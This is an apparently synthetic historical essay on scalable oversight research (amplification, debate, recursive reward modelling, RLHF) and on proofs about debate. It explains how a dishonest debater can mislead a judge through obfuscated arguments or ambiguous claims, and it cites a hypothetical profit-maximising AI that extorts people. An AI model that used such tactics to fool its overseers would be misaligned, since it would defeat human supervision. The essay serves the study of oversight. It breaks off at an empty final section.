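# Scalable oversight before and after GPT-3: did the research programme continue or break?

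## The oversight problem, the three proposals and the dispute over dates

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system a reliable training signal on tasks that people cannot easily judge. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Between 2016 and 2018, a few researchers, most of them at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed three methods for it, called amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. In all three, people supervise a strong system with the help of other AI systems. Nobody then had a language model (a program trained to predict text) that could hold a useful conversation. OpenAI's GPT models changed this from 2019 on, and by 2024 researchers had tried each method on language models in some form. People who took part disagree about whether the original research programme continued with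 better models or ended and was replaced by a different one under the same name. If it ended, they also disagree about when.

### When the judge cannot judge

A machine learning system needs a training signal to improve. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal comes from. In Go, a short program can determine who won. For labelling an image or driving a car well, a person can demonstrate the task or grade the result. For tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network, one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to grade it. Long-run results arrive too slowly to learn from. A measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, is available quickly, but a system that optimises hard for it may learn to make results look better than they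 are.

For example, a judge might have to rate summaries of a long novel she has not read. She can tell whether a summary is fluent and coherent, but not whether the ending it describes is made up. If a system is trained on her ratings, it learns to write summaries that look right to someone who hasn't read the book.

Later authors credit the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. (The abstract uses "scalable supervision" instead.) The term was narrower then than it is now. It covered cases where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to check it, but checking it often is impractical. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could tell which objects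 to keep by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object. The true measure of its work might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but a more practical measure is whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

The main remedy Amodei and colleagues proposed was a variant of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a reward. The agent would be scored on all its attempts but see its reward on only a small share of them, so it would have to learn which easily observed signs predict the real reward. Throughout, a judge can reach the correct verdict with enough effort, and they did not consider a judge who looks for hours and still gets it wrong. The closest they came to the later proposals was a short passage on hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a top-level agent assigns work to sub-agents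 and rewards them for it. They offered this as a way to learn from rare rewards.

Over the next few years the term took on a broader meaning, but papers kept citing the 2016 paper for it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses both meanings. For ordinary systems, scalable oversight concerns data and human effort, and for a system intelligent enough to deceive its designers, it concerns safety. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance. They cited the 2016 paper for this definition, but that paper does not contain it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of frequent checking and the difficulty of the judgment as two separate challenges under scalable oversight, with book summaries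 as an example of difficulty.

The problems of cost and difficulty are separate. More money and time solve the first but need not solve the second. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Conversely, solving the problem of difficulty does not reduce the cost. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the name "amplified oversight" for methods that let people judge what they could not judge alone, and warns that even if these work, applying them to every action of a powerful system would cost too much. It suggests having cheaper AI judges cover the rest, which is the 2016 problem again. The novel is a borderline case, and a convenient test case, because the judge could in principle read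 it to check.

The wide meaning is now the usual one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theoretical paper, addresses how to supervise training accurately when tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Nobody has a general answer. Jan Leike, who led the work on recursive reward modelling, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard tasks without clear-cut answers, made little progress and does not know why. Boaz Barak is more optimistic in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks AI has arguably passed the level at which human supervision could ensure safety, yet alignment has kept improving.

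### Reward models

Everything that follows builds on a technique from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. From many such choices, a neural network called the reward model learned to predict which clip a person would prefer. The agent then trained to score well with the reward model, so people needed to give feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. They kept supplying new comparisons throughout training, because an agent trained against a fixed reward model learns to exploit that model's flaws.

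RLHF is a good answer to the problem of 2016, because a reward model trained on a small number of human judgments can rate many more outputs than people could. It does not correct a judge's mistakes, since the reward model learns to predict her choices, including the mistaken ones. A reward model trained on the ratings of our judge who has not read the novel will give a high score to a fluent summary with a false ending. The three proposals start from this limitation.

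### Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling

In amplification, the judge gets help from the system she is training. She splits a hard question into easier subquestions, gives those to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The model is then trained to give her final answer directly, and the process repeats with a slightly better helper. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces the amplifying step to a person answering a question with access to the model. With the novel, she might go from "Is this summary accurate?" to "Does the heroine die, as the summary says?", then to "What happens to her in chapter 30?", and so on until the passages are short enough for anyone to read. Christiano and colleagues discussed this kind of case, in which a document is too long for the person to see whole and she looks at small parts as she needs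 them. At first the model's answers are noise, so she can handle only questions she could answer alone. The model learns those simple answers, which lets her handle slightly harder questions in the next round. To save her labour, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. The training uses no outside score. What counts as a good summary depends entirely on what she asks and how she combines the answers, so the method works only if she splits the questions well. Her subquestions could all miss an irony that runs through the whole novel but isn't visible on any single page.

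Debate replaces the helper with two opponents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge names the winner. Suppose two debaters summarise a four-hundred-page book, one saying that the heroine dies and the other that she emigrates. Each can show the judge passages from the book. The judge need not read all of it, because two strong opponents will narrow their disagreement to the one passage that decides it. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper says must be tested by experiment in each setting. It also requires that the passages debaters reveal be genuine and that the exchange settle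 down, so that the last statement does not sway the judge as easily as the first. Even then, the method may fail if an argument depends on concepts the judge cannot grasp. Debate differs from amplification in that the subquestions are answered by a party defending its own answer rather than by an independent copy of the model.

Recursive reward modelling adds assistants to RLHF. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed to train a system on a narrow task that people can judge, use it to help them evaluate the next system's work on a broader task, and repeat. Their example is an AI that writes a fantasy novel while other AIs summarise the plot for the user, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. For our judge, one assistant might list the events of each chapter and another might compare the summary with the list. She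 first trains these assistants by RLHF on jobs small enough for her to check. Then she uses their reports to rate whole summaries, and her ratings train the summariser's reward model. The main assumption is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Leike and colleagues admitted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where the bare answer gives the evaluator nothing to work with, but thought that asking for an explanation would solve this. Two worries remained open. If the assistants' jobs leave out some aspect of the summary, training may not constrain how the summariser handles it. Small errors by the assistants may also grow from one round to the next.

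The three research groups knew that their proposals were closely related. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and devoted a section of their paper to an "approximate equivalence" between the two. Leike and colleagues called recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened?* (2026) calls the three proposals "maybe-probably-equivalent". All three are based on the idea that people can supervise systems stronger than themselves if AI helps them do it.

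### What would count as a break

Both sides of the dispute talk of paradigms and programmes, words that come from the philosophy of science and carry more exact meanings there.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used "paradigm" in two senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and even metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a piece of solved research that others take as their model, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests how to attack them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. Scientists who share an exemplar can do what Kuhn called normal science, the steady solving of puzzles. If enough stubborn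 anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and a revolution may replace it. The new paradigm may leave unexplained something the old one seemed to explain, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss.

A young science has no paradigm. Rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over methods and fundamentals, until one school solves a shared problem so impressively that the others' followers join it. Some alignment researchers say their field has never left this stage. In their view, newcomers still classify a piece of work by asking which school it comes from, and researchers disagree about what kind of AI they are preparing for and what good behaviour would be. If they are right, there was no paradigm to overthrow in 2018, and language models could at most have given the field its first.

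People in the field use the word "paradigm" freely. Ngo writes of a "partial paradigm shift" toward practical, empirical work around the time of OpenAI's founding. Bowman and colleagues apply the word to an experimental design called sandwiching, in which people without expertise supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the outcome afterwards. This second use is closer to Kuhn's, because the design supplies the puzzles, the method and the scoring rule.

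Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who thought Kuhn had made scientific change look irrational, took a series of theories as his unit of analysis. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) held that a research programme has a hard core, which its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a test goes badly. He imagined a planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation, supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. If that fails, he supposes that a cloud of dust hides the unseen planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. Lakatos accepted such revisions as long as each new version predicts more than the last and some of the new predictions come true now and then. He called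 a programme that meets these conditions progressive. A programme degenerates when its revisions merely explain failures away.

A programme also has a plan for its own growth. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun, a model he must have known was false, and then added complications roughly in the order he had foreseen. So it matters to a Lakatosian whether the researchers of 2018 saw their small experiments as a first model of this kind and already meant to move on to language.

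The sentence about AI help is the obvious candidate for a hard core. The protective belt would then hold each method's own assumptions: that questions can be broken into manageable pieces, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and that evaluating is easier than producing. When a debate experiment fails, a defender can blame the judges, the questions or the way the debaters trained, and keep the core. Lakatos's framework is hard to apply here because he was writing about theories of nature, whereas this core concerns what a method can achieve. Its predictions therefore have to take a form like "judges with this help will be right more often than judges without it". A more serious difficulty is that almost any use of AI in grading AI fits the core as it stands, which makes continuity too easy to prove.

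Four narrower questions give the claim something to fail at.

1. **Did the problem stay the same?** Work on tasks that people cannot judge is one thing, and work on tasks that they can judge at a price is another. By this test the first change came early: the papers of 2018 already dealt with a harder problem than the one that Amodei and colleagues had named in 2016.
2. **Did the proposed solution stay the same?** The original methods contain subquestions, opposing debaters or trained assistants, and they all end in training a system on the resulting judgments. A model that helps someone mark answers, with no training on the marks, keeps half of this.
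3. **Did the material stay the same?** It plainly did not. The experiments in the 2018 papers on amplification and debate used small algorithmic puzzles and images of digits, and later ones used language models. What people dispute is how much that matters.
4. **Did the standard of success stay the same?** An experiment may count as a success because a judge with help reaches the truth more often, because people like the output better, or because a proof goes through. These can come apart.

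Lakatos and Kuhn would both count new material alone as ordinary growth. A change in the second answer alone looks like a repair to Lakatos's protective belt. If the problem and the standard both changed, Kuhn's vocabulary fits better, because in his account an exemplar sets both. Mixed cases are harder to classify, such as a paper that keeps the 2018 problem in its introduction but measures something else in its results.

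### The rival dates

The reference points in this chronology are OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Those who see a break in the research programme place it at one of four points.

- **2016–2018.** The turn came with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the three proposals, when part of the alignment field took up machine learning as engineers practised it. Language models arrived afterwards and changed the material.
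- **2019–2020.** The turn came with GPT-2 and GPT-3, when the people behind the proposals began to apply RLHF to text.
- **2022.** The turn came with ChatGPT, which put a model trained by RLHF in front of the public. In the same month Bowman and colleagues published their sandwiching experiment and remarked that there had been "relatively little empirical work to date" on the proposed methods.
- **2023–2024.** The turn came only when language models could argue a case well enough for researchers to set them against each other before a judge, as the 2018 paper on debate had described.

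## What the authors planned and tried before GPT-3

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should work mainly on "prosaic" AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most of what people can do, and a prosaic one would be built with known techniques, without new insight into how intelligence works. Engineers could already write code that might become such a system with enough computing power and tuning, but they had no code for making it act on its owners' wishes. Christiano imagined an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might produce cheaper widgets, but it might also extort people and influence government policy. Its shareholders could count on receiving the profits only while they controlled its hardware or its reward signal.

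Christiano thought the work could begin at once, because proposals for alignment depended little on unknowns such as the design of the network or the best way to train it. He put the chance that someone would build prosaic AGI above 10%, and higher if AGI came soon, which was also when alignment research would matter most. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected the attempt to fail because they believed nobody could align an AI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that no argument for this was close to rigorous. He added that if they were right, people needed to find out early, since only coordination could then prevent a catastrophe.

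This bears on whether language models broke the programme. If a method hardly depends on the type of model, its developers should expect to use it with other types, much as Newton expected to replace his simplified model of a planet as a point. Christiano did not predict language models, though. He thought a superhuman prosaic system would most likely learn by reinforcement, and the example that came easily to him was a game-playing system.

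### Reward learning in games and simulated robots

The 2017 experiments on human preferences used that kind of system. Christiano and colleagues took eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games and hid the score from the agent. Contractors read a description of each task, one or two sentences long, and then chose between pairs of clips, at three to five seconds a choice. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every moment of a clip. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

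exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of one half, and as the gap widens, the clip with the higher total becomes more likely to be chosen. Chess ratings similarly turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. The authors also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

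With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents that could see the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learned better from human feedback than from the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The authors also used 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function.

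This was good evidence on cost. Some 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. It did not show whether people could supervise tasks that are hard to judge, since anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet. Each result with real human feedback also rests on a single training run. Christiano and colleagues gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of everyday jobs, but none that involved text.

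### Amplification on puzzles

In the 2018 amplification experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a hand-written program that splits questions, and chose five puzzles that such a program can split. In one, the model is given a rule that rearranges 64 items, and must work out where an item ends up after the rule has been applied for, for example, 20 rounds. The program has the model find where the item is after 10 rounds, and then where an item starting from that place would be after 10 more. The model can do this only if it has already learned to answer 10-round questions. It learns those from 5-round questions, and so on down to a single round, which the program can look up. Another puzzle was to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network of 64.

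The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So a model can learn to answer hard questions when it is given a way to split them and a supply of simple facts. The authors wrote that their results gave no evidence on whether people can split the questions that matter.

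Their model was a Transformer, the same basic design as the GPT models, but its vocabulary was 10 to 30 symbols. They expected realistic tasks to need far more examples of how a person splits questions, because predicting the person's choices might require "a high-quality language model". Their most detailed example of a realistic task was comparing two plans for a city's public transport. Its subquestions, which would be hard to ask without words, concern which groups of passengers each plan would serve badly, what comparable projects have cost, and how to weigh costs now against costs much later.

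Christiano and colleagues also suspected that in many important applications they would fit a reward model to the judgments of the person and her helpers, and use it to train the system instead of having the system copy her answers. This is RLHF with a better-informed judge, so a later amplification experiment that uses RLHF still follows the 2018 plan, provided that the judge gets help with subquestions.

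### A debate over one digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In a blog post of May 2018, Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with an image of a 5:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the whole image. The judge, a neural network, sees none of it.
2. Alice claims that the digit is a 6, and Bob claims that it is a 5. Neither may change the claim later.
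3. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has six. They may choose only pixels that are part of the written digit, and they cannot fake one.
4. Alice picks pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6 just as well. Bob picks pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing.
5. The judge compares how strongly the six pixels suggest a 5 with how strongly they suggest a 6, and ignores the other eight digits. It chooses 5, and Bob wins.

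The judge had learned beforehand to recognise digits from a few pixels picked at random. Irving and colleagues compared its accuracy on such random pixels with the share of debates that the honest player won:

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the claim | Debate, liar committed to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

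In the last column, the liar got to try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them worked, so the column is less generous than it may look given that the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten. The liar's commitment to one digit accounts for about two thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half with six. An uncommitted liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, and can aim for a different one as the pixels are revealed. In the example of the novel from the previous section, a committed debater would have to defend the claim that the heroine emigrates, while an uncommitted one would only need to make the judge doubt that she dies.

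The experiment tested less than a reader might infer from the numbers. The debaters were not trained to debate. They chose each move by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge, so the result concerns what happens when both sides play very well and leaves open whether training would produce such play. The authors also decided in advance which debater would lie. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they could see the image, and the authors acknowledged that they had substituted "knows more" for "thinks better". The debaters could reveal only real pixels, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. In a debate about a novel, by contrast, most of what a debater says is a claim that the judge can't check on the spot.

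Outsiders also saw that the work had far to go. In MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia called it very preliminary and suspected it was circular. He said the AI systems may need a solid grasp of human values before they can debate questions of value in terms a human judge understands. Iyad Rahwan of MIT pointed out that nobody yet knew how to automate argument in natural language.

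### What they wrote about language

Irving and colleagues agreed with Rahwan's point. They called natural-language debate their "eventual goal" but wrote, nine months before GPT-2, that dialogue models were still far from human performance. They wanted to test debate in natural language as soon as possible, if necessary in a narrower form of dialogue than open conversation.

Leike and colleagues framed their proposal in terms of reinforcement learning, and the successes they could cite were in grid puzzles, Atari games and simulated movement. Yet their worked examples were the fantasy novel and a research paper. For the paper, one agent runs the experiments and writes them up, while another checks that the experiments were done correctly and the results reported accurately. They also suggested that alignment might be easier for agents that are already good at a broad range of real-world tasks.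 Such an agent may have had to learn concepts like fairness and cooperation, so people would need to give it less feedback to convey what they want. A similar argument could apply to a language model trained on a large amount of human writing, but they did not make that connection.

They warned that the proposal was a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modelling scales, not a plan that would produce alignment once carried out. By that description, a clear negative result would also have counted as following the programme.

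Irving and Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019, the month of GPT-2's release. They still considered real debates in natural language "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems", and proposed that people play the debaters until models could do so.

Two weeks later, in the Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (published 6 March 2019), Irving said that OpenAI was already trying to move its debate work into natural language. He said that all the machine-learning experiments so far had used images because images are easier. The language work had begun with what he called "zero step" or "one step" debate, in which a language model answers a question and a person judges the answer. In the next step, a model would also produce a counterargument. The same model could play both parts, rewarded first for answering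 well and then for refuting the answer. Irving hoped that ordinary language models would be enough, so that his team could adopt whatever architecture worked best elsewhere, and he would add a search like AlphaGo's only if necessary.

A zero-step debate has no debate in it and is simply RLHF applied to text, as in the fine-tuning of GPT-2 that OpenAI published later that year. It could be, in Lakatos's terms, the deliberately crude first model in a planned series, or it could equally be a different, easier project given the same name. The interview alone isn't enough to tell which, because that depends on whether anyone went on to add the second step.

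The texts prove that the move to language was planned. The people who made the proposals wrote about it before they had a capable language model, and by March 2019 one of them could describe the order of the steps. So the arrival of text cannot by itself count as a break, in 2019 or at any other date. But the texts don't establish that the later work carried out the plan. Naming natural language as future work does not commit a researcher to pursuing it, and an experiment from 2021 could match a sentence from 2018 but have been run because of a product, or because the new models made it easy. Most of the explicit statements also come from Irving, alone or with co-authors, so they are better evidence of his intentions than of OpenAI's.

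### The Reflection team

OpenAI had a team for this work, called Reflection. In *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk on 24 April, Irving (2019) listed it alongside three other safety teams, Clarity, Robustness and Foresight. Reflection's job was to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to get answers they would still endorse after thinking it over. One slide plotted the reward a human judge would predict against the actual reward as AI grows stronger, to show how direct human feedback might break down above human level. Irving proposed having AIs help supervise AIs, and introduced amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as a few "closely related" ways to do so. He planned to spend most of the talk on debate and to skip recursive reward modelling, DeepMind's version, unless the audience was curious. Elsewhere, the slides listed natural language among the goals of OpenAI's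 capabilities researchers.

The methods were already changing by the time of Irving's talk. In the 2018 version of amplification, the model learned to copy the judge's answer. In the version Irving described a year later, the model answered first, and the judge then asked subquestions and scored the answer. Christiano and colleagues had expected to need this variant, and Irving presented it simply as amplification.

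Irving acknowledged problems that debate had not yet solved. Suppose Alice argues that there are no black swans because Bob would otherwise have found one. Bob's failure to produce one is good evidence only if he is very capable, and the judge may not know whether he is. Debate also had trouble with simple statistics. Without random sampling, two debaters who disagree about the average human height have to keep halving the world's population until they disagree about one person, which takes about 33 steps. Random sampling would reduce this to a couple of steps, but Irving had not worked out the details. He remarked that it would be embarrassing if elaborate alignment schemes could not do statistics.

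He worried most about the judge. He believed that debate and amplification depend on whether the judge's ability is above some threshold. Below it they get nowhere or end in disaster, and above it they can align systems much stronger than the judge. People seemed to him close to the threshold, but he could not tell on which side. He called the threshold itself mostly an educated guess, one that Christiano shared. He proposed measuring the margin with questions whose answers are known, rewarding a debater more for a successful lie than for successful honesty and increasing the difference until honesty loses. This would show how strong an incentive to lie a judge can withstand. Testing which of two systems' answers people prefer would not measure this.

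## Proofs about debate, 2018 to 2026

Irving's threshold for judges was an educated guess, but other claims about debate have been proved. These proofs treat the judge as a weak computer program and concern what it can settle using the arguments of two much stronger debaters.

### From checking an answer to judging a debate

Complexity theory classifies questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such programs can answer. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time program, H, gave the debaters unlimited computing power, and asked which questions H could answer with their help.

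A single adviser takes H from P to NP, the class of questions where a yes comes with evidence that H can check. H may be unable to find the factors of a large number, but if an adviser supplies two candidates, H can multiply them. The answer is yes if

there is an x such that H(question, x) accepts.

A second debater adds an objection. Alice proposes x, Bob replies with y, and Alice deserves to win if

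there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) accepts.

H doesn't have to check every y, which might be impossible because there may be far too many, since Bob wants Alice to lose and will choose the y that hurts her most. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is two lines long, because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE question has this alternating form.

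The paper's example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below some 300-digit number. The judge can test whether one number is prime but could never test them all. Alice also states the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 1,000 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

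Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" because they did not expect trained models to play perfectly. The proof gave them hope that the models' ability, rather than the judge's, would limit debate.

A 1992 theorem shows that, in theory, one adviser answering a series of random questions can do as much as two debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why researchers still wanted the second debater. The 1992 proof works only if the judge's procedure is written out as mathematics, but human judgment is a black box that people can question but not read like code. The debate theorem still holds when the judge consults a black box, a property called relativising. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any such result to matter for AI safety.

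### Questioning a copy

Plain debate can fail when its subject is too large to describe exactly to the judge, because a liar can exploit the ambiguity. Suppose the novel from the earlier examples has two characters called Mrs Gray, the heroine and her mother-in-law. Alice claims that Mrs Gray is the heroine and that Mrs Gray dies in chapter 30. If Bob challenges the first claim, Alice says she meant the younger woman, and if he challenges the second, she says she meant the mother-in-law.

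The remedy is cross-examination, which Beth Barnes of OpenAI and Christiano introduced after experiments with human debaters. Bob puts his question to a separate copy of Alice that does not know which claim he will challenge. The copies have to give the same answer to "Which Mrs Gray?", because Bob will show the judge any two answers that differ.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported that cross-examination raises the bound from PSPACE to NEXP. For a problem in NEXP, every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. Alice could not write out a proof of that length, but with cross-examination she doesn't have to. Bob can ask one copy of her for line seven billion and other copies for the lines before it. The copies cannot confer, so to stay consistent they must all answer according to one fixed proof.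 If the conclusion is false, some line does not follow from the earlier ones, and Bob points the judge to it.

### The flaw nobody can find

Both bounds assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw. *Debate update* is mainly about what happens without that assumption.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. If Bob knows which step is wrong, he names the half of the argument that contains it, then the half of that half, and so on. After about ten halvings, only the wrong step is left for the judge to check. If Bob knows only that the conclusion is false, he has to guess which half to name each time. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, about the same as picking the wrong step at random. In the other 99.9% of debates, the judge finds a correct step and Alice wins.

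The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because true ones may be just as long, and a dishonest Bob can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere. If she initially thinks Alice is 50% likely to be honest, finding that one random step out of 1,000 is correct raises that probability only to about 50.03%. Bob could check all 1,000 steps himself, but not if there were a trillion, or if he couldn't tell whether the individual steps were correct.

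Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and show how to construct them in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it is not. She then splits each claim in a similar way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

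Barnes and Christiano's other illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody is known to have found them. Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than following his test. They were more worried by debates that people had held for them on physics questions, in which they could find nothing that distinguished the dishonest arguments from honest ones. Irving and others had raised the general problem years before. The new finding was how often people could build such arguments in ordinary language.

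The problem greatly weakened the theoretical case for debate. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use random choices and make an occasional error. In effect, the second debater barely helps the judge. The problem also affects amplification, since a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and may not notice this from the replies. When Filan (2021) interviewed Barnes in April 2021, Barnes was considering whether to supplement debate with "imitative generalization", a proposal for supervising what models learn from patterns in data, since such knowledge is hard to defend step by step.

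### Short arguments and sturdy ones

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could still trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, and those robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. Later proofs have dealt with both kinds.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers arguments short enough to write out in full. In its simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob reads all of it and names a step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks that step. With 1,000 steps, Bob does roughly as much work as Alice and the person makes one judgment. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing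 power.

The debaters must be able to predict what a person would say about any step. People also disagree with each other, so in a second protocol Alice states probabilities. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, she might estimate that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters vote and the judge compares the share who call it flawed with her estimate. Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument, so the protocol covers only arguments in which shifting every probability by at most ε shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K × ε. The number of human verdicts grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. For K = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step, a number that would have to be cut before anyone could use it in practice.

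The more basic assumption is that Alice can write out her whole argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument may be short in a form that an AI can judge but far too long to produce in a form that people can judge. The debaters then have to split the argument and look at only part of it, which brings back the obfuscated-arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with the robust arguments by changing what Bob has to do:

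1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. He doesn't have to say which is false.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has set too high or too low, and splits it in turn.
4. At the bottom, a person judges one small claim. Alice earns points along the way for each error in Bob's estimates whose direction she gets right.

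In the 1,000-step example, suppose Alice repeatedly splits the argument in half. Bob gives each half a 50% chance of being sound, each quarter 75%, and each single step 99.9%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't say which estimate is wrong and earns very little. An honest Alice with a true 1,000-step argument has a similar difficulty, because Bob can give the same estimates and she can only show that he is off by 0.1% on each single step.

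So the protocol works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts never become a large doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step can make the conclusion certain to fail. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which the paper treats as a loss of usefulness, not of safety. An honest Alice must also be able to answer all her own subquestions. The guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

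The first preprint, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

### Results from 2026

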